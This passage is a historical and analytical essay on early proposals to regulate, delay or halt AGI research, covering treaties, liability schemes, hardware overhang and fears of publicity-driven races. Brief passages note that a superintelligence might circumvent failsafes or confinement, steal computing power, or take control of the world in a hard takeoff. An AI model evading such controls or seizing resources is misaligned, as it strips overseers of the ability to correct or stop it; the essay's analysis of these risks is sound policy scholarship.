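### Wilson's treaty

Grant Wilson, a lawyer at a small research group called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, probably wrote the most detailed early proposal. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), he proposed a single treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with room to add other technologies later. He thought only bioengineering posed an immediate danger of global catastrophe.

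A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would run the treaty. If it found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded the acceptable level, every member state would have to regulate the technology or prohibit it until researchers knew more. The people who wanted to develop it would have to rebut the concern before they could continue. Member states could overrule the body by a majority or two-thirds vote.

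For risks that remain impossible to estimate even after a lot of research, Wilson suggested that the experts identify an extremely bad worst case and require precautions against it, however unlikely it seemed, provided the cost was modest. His example for AI was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that controlled weapons. This example is weak because a superintelligence might find a way around the failsafe. Giving up AGI altogether would cost too much to qualify as such a precaution. Wilson's other option was to ban or restrict a technology until scientists could show that its worst effects would fall short of a global catastrophe.

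That option would have amounted to a moratorium on AGI. Nobody in 2013 had a design for a Friendly AI, so no developer could have met the burden of proof, and the ban would have lasted until someone worked out how to build one. But the experts would first have had to agree that there were grounds for concern.

Wilson did not want scientists to make that judgement alone. His example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which a few people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory's own scientists assessed the danger and found no significant risk. Opponents sued in several countries, and a US appeals court held that their fears were too speculative to show a credible threat of harm. The case is a poor example of a neglected danger, since most physicists thought the fears were groundless, but it does show how hard it is to bring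 an improbable catastrophe before a judge. Wilson therefore proposed special courts with scientifically literate judges, who would have to consider minority scientific opinions.

His treaty would also require dangerous laboratories to register and open their records to inspectors. Scientists would belong to professional bodies modelled on American bar associations, which can require lawyers to report one another's misconduct. Such a duty could help expose secret AGI projects. If each member of a project independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 95% for a project of 100 people and 14% for a project of five. Like most ways of detecting AGI research, this one works much better if AGI requires a large team.

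Wilson recognised that researchers would move to any state outside the treaty, and concluded that all states should join. He said little about what to do if one refused. Wilson and Baum (2013) considered how to bring such a treaty about in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They considered starting with the UN Environment Programme, but AI seemed to fall outside its mandate. They thought a new international body might be the best option.

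### Scherer's certificates

Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, proposed a much milder scheme in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, written around 2015. Congress would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe, but the agency could not ban uncertified ones. The makers and sellers of certified systems would have limited liability for any harm, while those of uncertified systems would be strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence. Companies would seek certification to avoid expensive lawsuits.

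Scherer shared the doubts of McGinnis and others about policing the research itself. He added that AI developers can work on the same project from different countries and combine components that other people designed for other purposes. His scheme depends less on finding the developers, because it works mainly through the courts once somebody sells or uses a system.

Liability is a sensible way to deal with a faulty medical program or a self-driving car, but it is a weak deterrent to a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $100 million.

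### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected many of these proposals in a technical report for MIRI in 2013 and published a journal version at the end of 2014. The 82-page report had more than 250 references. Sotala, who did most of the work, called it the first comprehensive survey of the field.

They divided the responses to AGI risk into three groups: actions by society, external constraints on an AGI (such as confining it to an isolated computer), and internal constraints that come from its design. They thought confinement was useful as a first line of defence, but cited a consensus that external constraints would not hold a true superintelligence. In the long run they put most hope in AGIs that learn human values or have humanlike designs. They sorted the actions by society into five kinds:

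| Response | What it involves | Sotala and Yampolskiy's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | Ignore AGI because it is remote, harmless, too early to work on, or welcome even if it replaces people | Requires unjustified confidence in at least one of these beliefs |
| Integrate AGIs into society | Give them property rights, laws and good values | Needs safe AGIs to enforce the rules, so work on those first |
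| Regulate research | Review boards, treaties, surveillance, funding for safety | Generally supportive, but unsure which approach would work best |
| Enhance humans | Improve human abilities, for example by running human minds on computers | Possibly useful, though AGIs would probably overtake people eventually |
| Relinquish the technology | Ban AGI or restrict the hardware it needs | Not viable |

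Their support for regulation was cautious. They expected companies to lobby over it, and developers who thought the danger was exaggerated to obey only the letter of the law. They also accepted that a single uncooperative nation might cause a catastrophe. They still favored regulation because governments had successfully regulated many technologies internationally, and an AGI arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes.

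They rejected relinquishment partly because it had no precedent. They also thought it had the same problems as regulation, but to a greater extent, and saw no theoretical reason to expect it to work in the future.

The missing precedent is stronger evidence the more often people have tried to set one. If twenty serious attempts to give up a general, multi-use technology had all failed, we could be fairly confident that the chance of success was below about 14%. After three failures, the chance could still be as high as 63% by the same standard. It is hard to name even three attempts. Nobody made a serious worldwide effort to abolish electricity or computers, because hardly anyone thought they might end the human race. So the record mostly shows that people rarely want to give up useful technologies, and it is weak evidence of what they would do if they believed one would kill them.

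The historical record is even less informative about a moratorium. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had cited Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s, and China, which gave up seafaring in the 1400s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that Japan fought in the Second World War and that China now has a navy. That is a good reply to someone who wants the world to give up AGI permanently. But historians dispute how far Japan gave up guns, and if it did, it went without them for about two centuries. Most people who want time for safety research would be satisfied with a much shorter delay.

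The survey's categories don't distinguish temporary bans from permanent ones. Wilson's treaty, under which experts could have research temporarily prohibited, appears under regulation, which Sotala and Yampolskiy supported. Weng's ban, which might also have been temporary, appears under relinquishment, which they dismissed. Yet both could have paused AGI research until some condition was met. Their other objection, that relinquishment shares the difficulties of regulation, applies to a temporary ban too, since it would also need inspectors, a definition of AGI and the agreement of rival governments. But they supported regulation despite those difficulties, so they needed a further reason to reject a moratorium.

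### What AI researchers thought

Any of these schemes would have needed support from AI experts, but few of them were worried. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control of AI, but saw value in more research on making complex systems behave predictably. Sotala and Yampolskiy took this as the mainstream academic view and concluded that governments were unlikely to regulate AGI in the near future.

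The panel was a discussion among invited researchers, and its short interim report gave no probabilities or vote counts. The report is good evidence that prominent AI scientists weren't alarmed, but it doesn't show how many in the field disagreed. The panelists were also judging the dangers of their own work, the same objection Wilson raised about the collider.

In 2011, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers trying to build AGI. The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's), doing the work of a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and exceeding human ability. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. Most thought enormous extra funding would make little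 difference to the timing.

The survey also asked how likely the outcome was to be bad for humanity if the first AI to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four people gave less than 20% in all three cases, and four gave more than 60% in all three, so people who were trying to build AGI did not all think it was safe. But only 21 people took part. Even if they had been randomly selected from AGI researchers, four out of 21 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 42%. They were not, and people who go to a conference on building AGI are more likely than other AI researchers to think it is possible soon. The questions covered when and how AGI would arrive, but not whether anyone should stop it.

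Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that experts could reliably predict AGI, because the experts disagreed so much. People develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, but a forecaster who predicts AGI in forty years would have to wait decades to find out. This is a reason to distrust both the AAAI panel's reassurance and the more alarming estimates.

Expert opinion has since moved far from the panel's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports median estimates of 5% or 10% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, depending on the question's wording. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Respondents to the 2024 survey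 disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress over the next five years would be better for humanity.

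## Hardware overhang as an argument against delay

One early argument for faster AI progress was that computers keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone knows how to program an AGI. If a ban held back only the programming, the first AGI would have far more computing power available than it needed, and its owners could run it very fast or in many copies at once. Some writers concluded that delaying AGI could make its arrival more dangerous because of this spare computing power, called a hardware overhang.

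### How cheap computers could make AGI arrive suddenly

Suppose a laboratory has just enough money to run one AGI at the speed of a human researcher. One extra researcher won't change the world quickly. Now suppose a ban delays the software by 15 years while the price of computing halves every 18 months. The price halves ten times, so the same money runs 2^10, or 1,024, copies. If the AGI can use the extra hardware to think faster instead, it does a year's thinking in under nine hours. A ten-year delay gives about a hundred times as much computing for the same money, and a three-year delay gives only four times as much.

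An overhang could also build up without a ban if the software took longer to develop than the hardware, and Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought there might be enough cheap hardware for thousands or millions of AGIs. Developers could copy each software improvement to all of them, and AGIs might quickly take over a large part of human work, although training them for some jobs would slow this down. People would have time to adjust if each upgrade added 1%, but not if a single upgrade took AGIs from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a human.

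They warned that nobody has a reliable way to convert the operations per second in Moravec's and Bostrom's brain estimates (10^14 and 10^17) into a supercomputer's floating-point operations. If we treat the two units as equal anyway, the fastest machine of November 2012, at 10^16, could have run 100 brain-sized AGIs on Moravec's estimate, or one at a tenth of human speed on Bostrom's. After 15 years of doubling, a machine of the same price could run about 100,000 on Moravec's estimate or about 100 on Bostrom's. The gap between the two brain estimates therefore changes the answer about as much as the 15-year delay does, by a factor of about a thousand.

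An AGI might also buy or steal access to vastly more computing power on other people's servers, as Yudkowsky (2013) described in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He illustrated the difference this makes with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to sustain the same growth, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can use existing chips could grow much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

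### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Shulman and Sandberg connected the overhang to the date of AGI in a conference talk in October 2010. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) started from an argument that several AI researchers had used to predict human-level AI before 2060. They argued that computers more powerful than a brain would be cheap within several decades, and that someone would probably write the software within two decades after that. Critics usually attack the second step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program human-level AI on it.

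Sandberg summarised the talk in a 2010 blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but software improvements often seemed to help more. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 (doubling about every 16 months) and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, yet AI had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten years.

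The two men concluded that the speed of the transition would depend on whether hardware or software was the obstacle to AGI. If it was hardware, someone would build the first AGI about as soon as the largest affordable computer could run it. Little computing power would be left for copies, so at first an intelligence explosion could grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If it was software, hardware would have passed the human level long before anyone found the missing insight, and the explosion could be very rapid. Change should therefore be gradual if AGI arrives early and sudden if it arrives late. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

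He considered a sudden transition dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AIs docile, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to compromise on safety. But he didn't recommend a general rush to AGI. He suggested building institutions to limit arms races, and perhaps even slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. He doubted that either would be popular, since few people would pay for extensive precautions against something that looked unlikely.

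Another option was to remove the software obstacles early. Sandberg presumed this would be very hard, because otherwise somebody would have done it. He was more hopeful that researchers could hasten brain emulation by working harder on brain scanning and the relevant neuroscience. Emulation needs so much computing power that hardware might be the last obstacle, in which case there would be little spare computing power when emulation arrived. But if the neuroscience took longer than the hardware, emulation would come with an overhang too.

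### Goertzel and Pitt's case for starting early

Goertzel and Pitt went further in 2012 and recommended developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They argued that turning the same AGI ideas into a working system would take longer in 2012 than in 2022, because computers, programming languages and algorithms were all improving. They wanted the work to be slow enough for developers to revise their designs and their theories of AGI ethics at each stage. At the pace of development in 2012, they thought AGI was in no danger of advancing faster than the ethics. If most of the work happened after the tools had greatly improved, people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead. They gave this as their reason for working on OpenCog.

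Starting early avoids the overhang only if it leads to finishing early. Suppose that AGI requires thirty years of insights and experiments that nobody can speed up. Work that began in 2012 would finish in 2042, after computing had become about a million times cheaper. If work began ten years later, computing would be another hundred times cheaper by the time it finished. Starting early would therefore make the overhang much smaller but still leave a very large one, and everyone would have ten fewer years to learn how to make an AGI safe. Goertzel and Pitt could answer that people would learn more about safety from working on real systems than from theorising without them. That is a good reason to build and study weak systems, but it doesn't show that anyone should hurry to build a strong one.

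### Would chips keep improving during a halt?

In 2010 it was reasonable to expect chips to improve without AGI research, because people wanted them for offices, phones and games, and the few AGI projects bought very few. But chip progress depends on demand. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, Moore's law breaks down partly because faster chips no longer accomplish much more than slower ones, so Intel has too little reason to build new factories. A ban on AI could have a similar effect if AI developers were a large part of the market, because their spending would help pay for the next generation of chips. If the ban stretched the doubling time from 18 months to three years, computing would become 32 times cheaper over a 15-year delay instead of 1,024 times.

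A ban could also cover the chips themselves. Berglas's proposed moratorium on faster chips, which included destroying existing processors, would in principle prevent an overhang by stopping hardware from improving. But Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he later decided nobody could effectively restrict hardware. Branwen's work on chip factories, however, suggests that governments could if enough of them cooperated.

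The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a halt that restrains AGI researchers but not chipmakers. Such a halt may well be more likely, because far more people would object to a ban on faster computers. But even a modest slowdown in chip development would help, and governments could agree to one without accepting Berglas's whole plan.

### Is software really the bottleneck?

Shulman and Sandberg compared an AGI that arrives early with one that arrives late because the software is hard to write. A ban would delay AGI for a different reason, and it could create an overhang where there would otherwise have been none. If hardware were the obstacle, AGI would normally arrive when the largest computers were just powerful enough. A ban that lasted beyond that date would let faster computers accumulate before AGI software ran on them.

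The accumulated hardware might not all be spare, though. If extra computing power can make up for missing insight, developers who resumed work after a ban could build the first AGI with cruder software. Suppose their program needed 200 times as much computing power as a well-designed one. After a 15-year ban, the money needed to run one copy of the well-designed program before the ban would run about five copies of the crude one. Better software would free the rest of the hardware later, perhaps quickly if the AGIs helped write it. Starting with crude software would make the first step less abrupt, but Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2001 that cheap computing also lets people build an AI they don't understand well enough to make Friendly.

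An overhang could also occur without any delay. If developing an AGI takes much more computing power than running one, its developers will own enough machines to run many copies as soon as they finish, and developing it sooner wouldn't avoid this.

### What a thousand copies could do

Sandberg's point about the 10,000 researchers weakens his own conclusion. If adding people does little to speed up research, adding copies of an AGI may not speed it up much either. A single AGI that thinks a thousand times faster wouldn't have to divide up the work, but it would still have to wait for experiments. If a tenth of a research project's time is spent waiting and the rest thinking, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes the project only about ten times faster, though a tenfold increase in the pace of AI research would still be alarming.

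The research institute Epoch AI makes a similar criticism of more recent forecasts. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that more researchers help only to the extent that people can divide research into useful tasks, work on them at the same time and recombine the results. The standard growth models leave out this limit and assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

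Others have argued that a sudden jump could happen without years of accumulated hardware. In 2025 the research group Forethought described a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate AI research and find better designs and training methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI could become dramatically more capable on existing chips. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that this could take AI from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years, but says the best objection is that a shortage of computing power might hold progress back. If that objection is right, cheap hardware matters more and a delay that lets it accumulate becomes more dangerous; otherwise, a sudden jump could happen with or without a delay.

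The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a jump would happen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the expectation of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human intelligence rests on growth assumptions without enough support. Even if he is right, an overhang could still cause disruption by producing a huge new workforce almost overnight.

### Is a sudden arrival worse than a gradual one?

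Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a "hard takeoff" when an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. They report Yudkowsky's view that this would be the worst case because people would have the least time to prepare and correct mistakes. In a slower transition, people could improve the AIs' ethics step by step without first needing a complete theory of human values.

But they also give an argument that a slow transition would be just as bad, because it would allow many AGIs to compete, and those with the fewest scruples might win. The transition also might not stay slow. After ten calm years, a hardware breakthrough could start a hard takeoff when people had stopped worrying about one.

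A sudden arrival of AGI is also less frightening if people already know how to make it safe. Yudkowsky wrote that a hard takeoff is not necessarily bad, because the result depends on the AI's goals. What people do during the delay therefore matters a great deal.

Suppose that a 15-year halt would shorten the transition from five years to six months. People would gain fifteen years to prepare before the first AGI and lose four and a half years in which to react to it. The halt would help unless a year of the transition were worth more than about 3.3 years of preparation. These numbers are invented, but the two sides need to argue about the relative value of those years. A year of the transition could easily be worth several earlier years, because researchers would have real AGIs to study and governments would find the danger much harder to dismiss. But some safety research may have to proceed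 one step at a time, and even a large number of frightened experts could not do fifteen years of it in six months.

If AI development had been halted in 2012, only a few dozen people would have used the extra years for safety research. If nobody had joined them, the halt might have ended with most safety problems still unsolved and computers a thousand times cheaper.

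## Fears that public alarm would cause a backlash or a race

A delay would have been worth more if thousands of people had used it for safety research. The obvious way to recruit them was to tell the public about the danger, but many in the early AI risk community were wary of doing so. Some feared that frightened politicians would pass hostile or clumsy laws that hurt the most careful researchers first. Some feared that loud warnings might make the subject look cranky or partisan. Others feared that warnings would show governments and companies that AGI was worth having, and so start a race. People often failed to distinguish these fears, although they call for different precautions.

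### A crackdown on careful researchers

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky wrote that the easiest path to superintelligent AI required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, "no interference from politicians" and no television fad. He wanted to win over technophiles first and approach the general public only when he had to. He thought that maybe the project should avoid becoming a public policy issue at all, if it could succeed that way.

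Yudkowsky thought writers could leave out the more shocking parts of the story, but a reader who later learned the rest should not feel deceived. In a February 2000 mailing list post, he praised a newspaper article about the Singularity and asked for more like it. He also doubted that silence could last, because he thought someone else would spread the idea if his group didn't.

He thought the United States was unlikely to pass a complete and enforceable ban on AI research unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected milder measures, such as cuts in government funding and rules requiring disclosure. He thought the project could move to Australia or China if the law became too inconvenient, and that it should keep copies of its work abroad in case it had to move. Under a complete ban, it might go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code. He had already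 given up a plan to run the AI across the Internet, largely because that would have attracted regulation and protest.

His statement that he would go abroad is good evidence that a ban would have driven out at least one committed developer. But it also means that the claim "someone would build it regardless" was partly a threat, since Yudkowsky saw a slight chance that legislators would drop a ban if they knew the project would leave.

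In 2000 he wanted to avoid interference so that he could finish an AI before a war fought with nanotechnology destroyed humanity. A year later he warned that a half-successful campaign against AI would hurt research on Friendly AI. His reason had changed, but he still distrusted politics. This suggests that he would have opposed regulation either way, though it doesn't refute his later argument.

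A clumsy law makes things worse if it slows careful projects more than careless ones. Suppose a careful project would finish in ten years and a careless one in twelve. A law that delays the careful project by four years and the careless one by one year would put the careless project ahead by a year. Before 2015, however, no careful project was close to finishing, and most of MIRI's work was theory, which a law against building AGI would hardly have affected.

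### Looking like cranks

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. One of them, the "signaling hazard", fits the fear of discredit well. Some topics attract crackpots, so serious academics avoid them for fear of looking flaky. Researchers may suffer undeserved damage to their reputations, and society may lose important research. Bostrom added that those who do enter such a field may use excessive formalism or expensive equipment because cranks find these hard to imitate.

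Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* listed open questions about publicity, including whether publicity for AI risk could be bad and whether anyone could get environmentalists to worry about existential risk. The commenter who had reported FHI's risk estimates replied that anything that made AI risk seem "more like an area for cranks" was bad publicity. The commenter also thought it would be difficult to win over environmentalists on AI, and expected small, focused pressure groups to do better than a large movement.

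The credibility of the people giving the warnings was also a problem. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post, discussed how listeners can dismiss someone's striking claims as a bid for attention and status. Listeners could easily suspect this of a small non-profit that asked for donations to save the world.

A movement could also become partisan. American opinion on climate change had split along party lines, and a campaign against AI that drew its members mostly from one party might have turned the other against AI safety. This risk is a weak reason to stay quiet, since a campaign could respond to it by recruiting from both parties.

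Silence can even make concern about AI risk less credible. Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers are privately worried, and each would say so if at least 50 others already had. Nobody speaks, so only cranks discuss the subject publicly. If 51 researchers speak up together, the rest can follow. An open letter is one way to arrange this.

### Advertising the prize

Anyone who warns that AGI could overpower humanity is also saying that AGI would be extremely powerful. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that AGI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controlled it. A government might believe this but dismiss the warning that nobody would control AGI.

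Suppose a government thinks losing control of an AGI would be four times as bad as controlling one would be good. If it ignores its rivals, it will want to build an AGI when it puts the chance of losing control below 20%. A campaign that convinces it AGI is possible but leaves its estimate of that risk at 10% will make it want to build one, while a campaign that raises the estimate to 30% will deter it. So whether alarm starts a race depends partly on whether people come to believe that AGI is dangerous or only that it is possible. If the government expects a rival to build AGI anyway, it may accept a much higher risk.

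Bostrom distinguished an "idea hazard", where spreading a general idea is dangerous, from an "attention hazard", where the idea is already public but discussing it makes it more prominent. AGI after 2000 was mostly an attention hazard, because Good had published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, since an adversary may infer that a secret is valuable. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to ignore it, and he hoped that studying existential risks would reduce them on balance. He did not try to weigh the harms of spreading information against the benefits, so his catalogue of hazards doesn't settle whether anyone should have publicised AI risk.

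He also gave a reason for a leading country not to race. A country with far better conventional weapons than its enemies gains little by rushing to invent the fission bomb, because the secret will leak and its enemies will eventually have the bomb too. Similarly, an already dominant country might lose by hastening AGI, even if it expected to build it first.

The usual example of a race set off by publicity is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Bostrom described the Apollo programme as a direct response to the embarrassment Sputnik caused the United States, and Goertzel and Pitt named their "AGI Sputnik" moment after it. But Americans were reacting to a satellite in orbit, and hardly at all to warnings about satellites. The analogy therefore gives more reason to fear an impressive demonstration than a public warning, and keeping quiet about the risk could not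 prevent someone else's demonstration.

Some people in the community even hoped for a demonstration that superintelligence was possible. The FHI commenter thought that an "oracle", a confined AI that only answers questions, might convince people of this while they still had time to take safety seriously. The commenter also wanted military development of AI to take priority over commercial and academic development, if possible, which implies more worry about companies and universities than about the military.

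### From a race to a war

A race could also turn into a war. In 2002, Bostrom discussed this problem for nanotechnology, where two roughly equal rivals might each have a strong incentive to strike first. He observed that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it. James Miller applied the same logic to AI in a scenario where the country losing a race to AGI launches a nuclear first strike.

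Suppose the losing country's leaders expect a nuclear war to kill 70% of their people, but put the chance that the rival's AGI will kill all of them at 80%. If a strike is certain to stop the AGI, 30% of the population survives on average, compared with 20% if they do nothing. If the strike has only an even chance of stopping it, the expected share of survivors falls to 18%, which is worse than doing nothing. An AGI project that had copied its work to several sites might well survive an attack, so the scenario requires leaders who are both desperate and very sure that a strike would work.

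Publicity could make leaders more desperate. A warning that nobody could control an AGI gives them less reason to build one, but no reason to tolerate a rival's project.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on artificial brains, forecast a different war in *The Artilect War* (2005). "Artilect" was his word for a godlike artificial intellect. He expected humanity to divide into "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would think the risk to humanity too great. He thought the Terrans would have to attack before the machines became too powerful to stop, and he predicted that billions would die, probably late in the twenty-first century. De Garis called himself a Cosmist, though an uneasy one.

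De Garis's war would be an extreme version of the crackdown, because the two sides would fight over whether anyone should build the machines, whereas Miller's countries both want AGI. He got his death toll partly by extrapolating the historical growth in war deaths, but no war in the sixty years before his book had killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. His scenario also requires a Terran movement large enough to fight a world war, and a movement that large could probably win elections and pass laws in many countries first.

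### Could governments both suppress AGI and race to build it?

Governments would be opposing AI in a crackdown but supporting it in a race, so anyone who cites both fears as reasons to avoid publicity has to explain how both could happen.

A backlash and a race could happen in different countries. A democracy might restrict its own researchers while a rival government hired more. They could also happen at different times. A government has little to lose by restricting AGI research while AGI looks remote, and little reason to race. Once AGI looks close, the same government may want it badly.

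A single government can also restrict private research while racing to build the technology itself. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took fissile material out of private hands and imposed strict secrecy on nuclear research, while the government went on building bombs. The Act also ended most nuclear co-operation with Britain, which decided to build its own bomb in January 1947. A similar law for AGI would be very bad for the early community's plans, since it would stop independent researchers and encourage at least two governments to build AGI.

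The atomic example depends on conditions that AGI did not meet before 2015. The bomb already existed, people had seen what it did, and its owners could control it. Without similar evidence about AGI, a crackdown would need voters who feared it and saw little benefit in it, and a race would need leaders who thought it was near, controllable and decisive. Without either set of beliefs, governments could ignore the subject, and most did.

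### The publicity of 2014–15

In 2002, Bostrom himself had advised building public awareness of existential risks so that people could have a constructive political debate about countermeasures. He complained that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risk. The public heard little about the danger from AI until 2014.

In May of that year the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in *The Independent* that creating AI might be the last great event in human history. In August Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing AI to summoning a demon and said he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race.

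The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, then held a private conference in Puerto Rico. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included Stuart Russell, the founders of DeepMind, and the deep learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Musk gave $10 million for this research, about twenty times the Singularity Institute's annual spending when Karnofsky interviewed its staff.

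No crackdown followed the letter. In October 2016, a White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. But the letter was a gentle request for research, and most experts still thought AGI was decades away, so we can't tell from this how governments would have reacted to a loud campaign for a ban.

The publicity did bring some ridicule. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and an American think tank gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI. But prominent scientists had now signed a letter on making AI safe, which made it easier for others to work on the problem. On balance, the fear of being discredited looks exaggerated, at least when well-known people deliver a moderate message.

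The fear of a race came closest to being right. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and the next month he proposed regulating it. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December, with $1 billion in pledges. Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites a July 2025 *Fortune* article reporting that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without any safety reports.

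The early writers had worried that governments and companies would hear about AGI's power and ignore its danger. Altman and Musk, however, had publicly stressed the danger, and Altman's email repeated the community's own argument that someone would build AGI regardless. Combined with their alarm, this argument gave them a reason to start a laboratory. If they had believed that governments could stop AGI, they might have campaigned for a halt instead.

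The publicity was probably only one of the causes. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, before most of the warnings, and neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012. Somebody might have founded a rival laboratory even if Hawking and Musk had said nothing.

Avoiding the general public would not necessarily have prevented a race. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company, through the Singularity Summit. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reasons to tease a critic, so he may have exaggerated. But Yudkowsky's plan in 2000 was to convert Silicon Valley first and the public later, and the people with the money and skill to join a race were in Silicon Valley.

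## Hopes for the Singularity as a reason not to stop

Most of the people who feared AGI in 2000 also badly wanted it. Many were transhumanists, who think people should use technology to escape the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. They saw a ban on AGI as a ban on the cure for nearly everything. This gave them a reason to dislike a halt, besides their reasons for thinking it impossible, and the dislike may have influenced their judgment that it was impossible.

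### What transhumanists expected to gain

Transhumanists hoped for longer lives and better minds well before anyone founded the Singularity Institute. They expected new medicine to end disease, and nanotechnology to reverse ageing and make goods so cheaply that nobody would be poor. Superintelligence mattered to them because it could do the research itself and might deliver all of this within a few years. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that people with such technology might greatly expand their mental capacities and live indefinitely.

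About 170,000 people now die every day. If a superintelligence could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. Someone who doesn't expect such cures wouldn't count those deaths as a reason against delay, so two people can agree about the danger of AGI and still disagree widely about how much harm waiting would do.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

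Yudkowsky's early writing is impatient. In October 1999, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave a hoped-for timeline in which the Singularity Institute announces in July 2007 that it is testing an AI and asks to borrow the world's spare computing power for a day. His *Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, set a target date of 2010. That September, someone on a mailing list asked whether the institute meant to do research or exercise a belief system. Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that "time is valuable".

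Yudkowsky's case for speed rested on a 1997 argument that he described and criticized in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* in September 2008. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally good, so that possibility makes no difference to what anyone should do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Humans had failed to discover it, so they needed a superintelligence to find it. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right or wrong.

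The argument depends on the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right and then do it. If that is true, a superintelligence can't go wrong, and there is no reason to slow its development.

Yudkowsky's upbringing also made him suspicious of caution. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes how he grew up believing that scientists and engineers had produced almost all human progress, while their opponents had resisted smallpox vaccination and anaesthesia in childbirth. He still thought much of this was true. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs but caused between 20,000 and 120,000, at least four times as many, by delaying good ones. A commenter objected that the estimate left out the people protected because the approval process deters sellers of useless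 medicines from applying. The estimate is also a poor guide to AGI, because it relies on counting casualties, and nobody would be left to count them if AGI killed everyone.

In 1997 or 1998 Yudkowsky noticed that nanotechnology could cause human extinction. He concluded that he must have been too attached to its benefits to see the danger. But he didn't reconsider the plans he had made in that state of mind. He still wanted humanity to go "full steam ahead on AI", "but now, with a different reason", which was that it had to have AI before nanotechnology.

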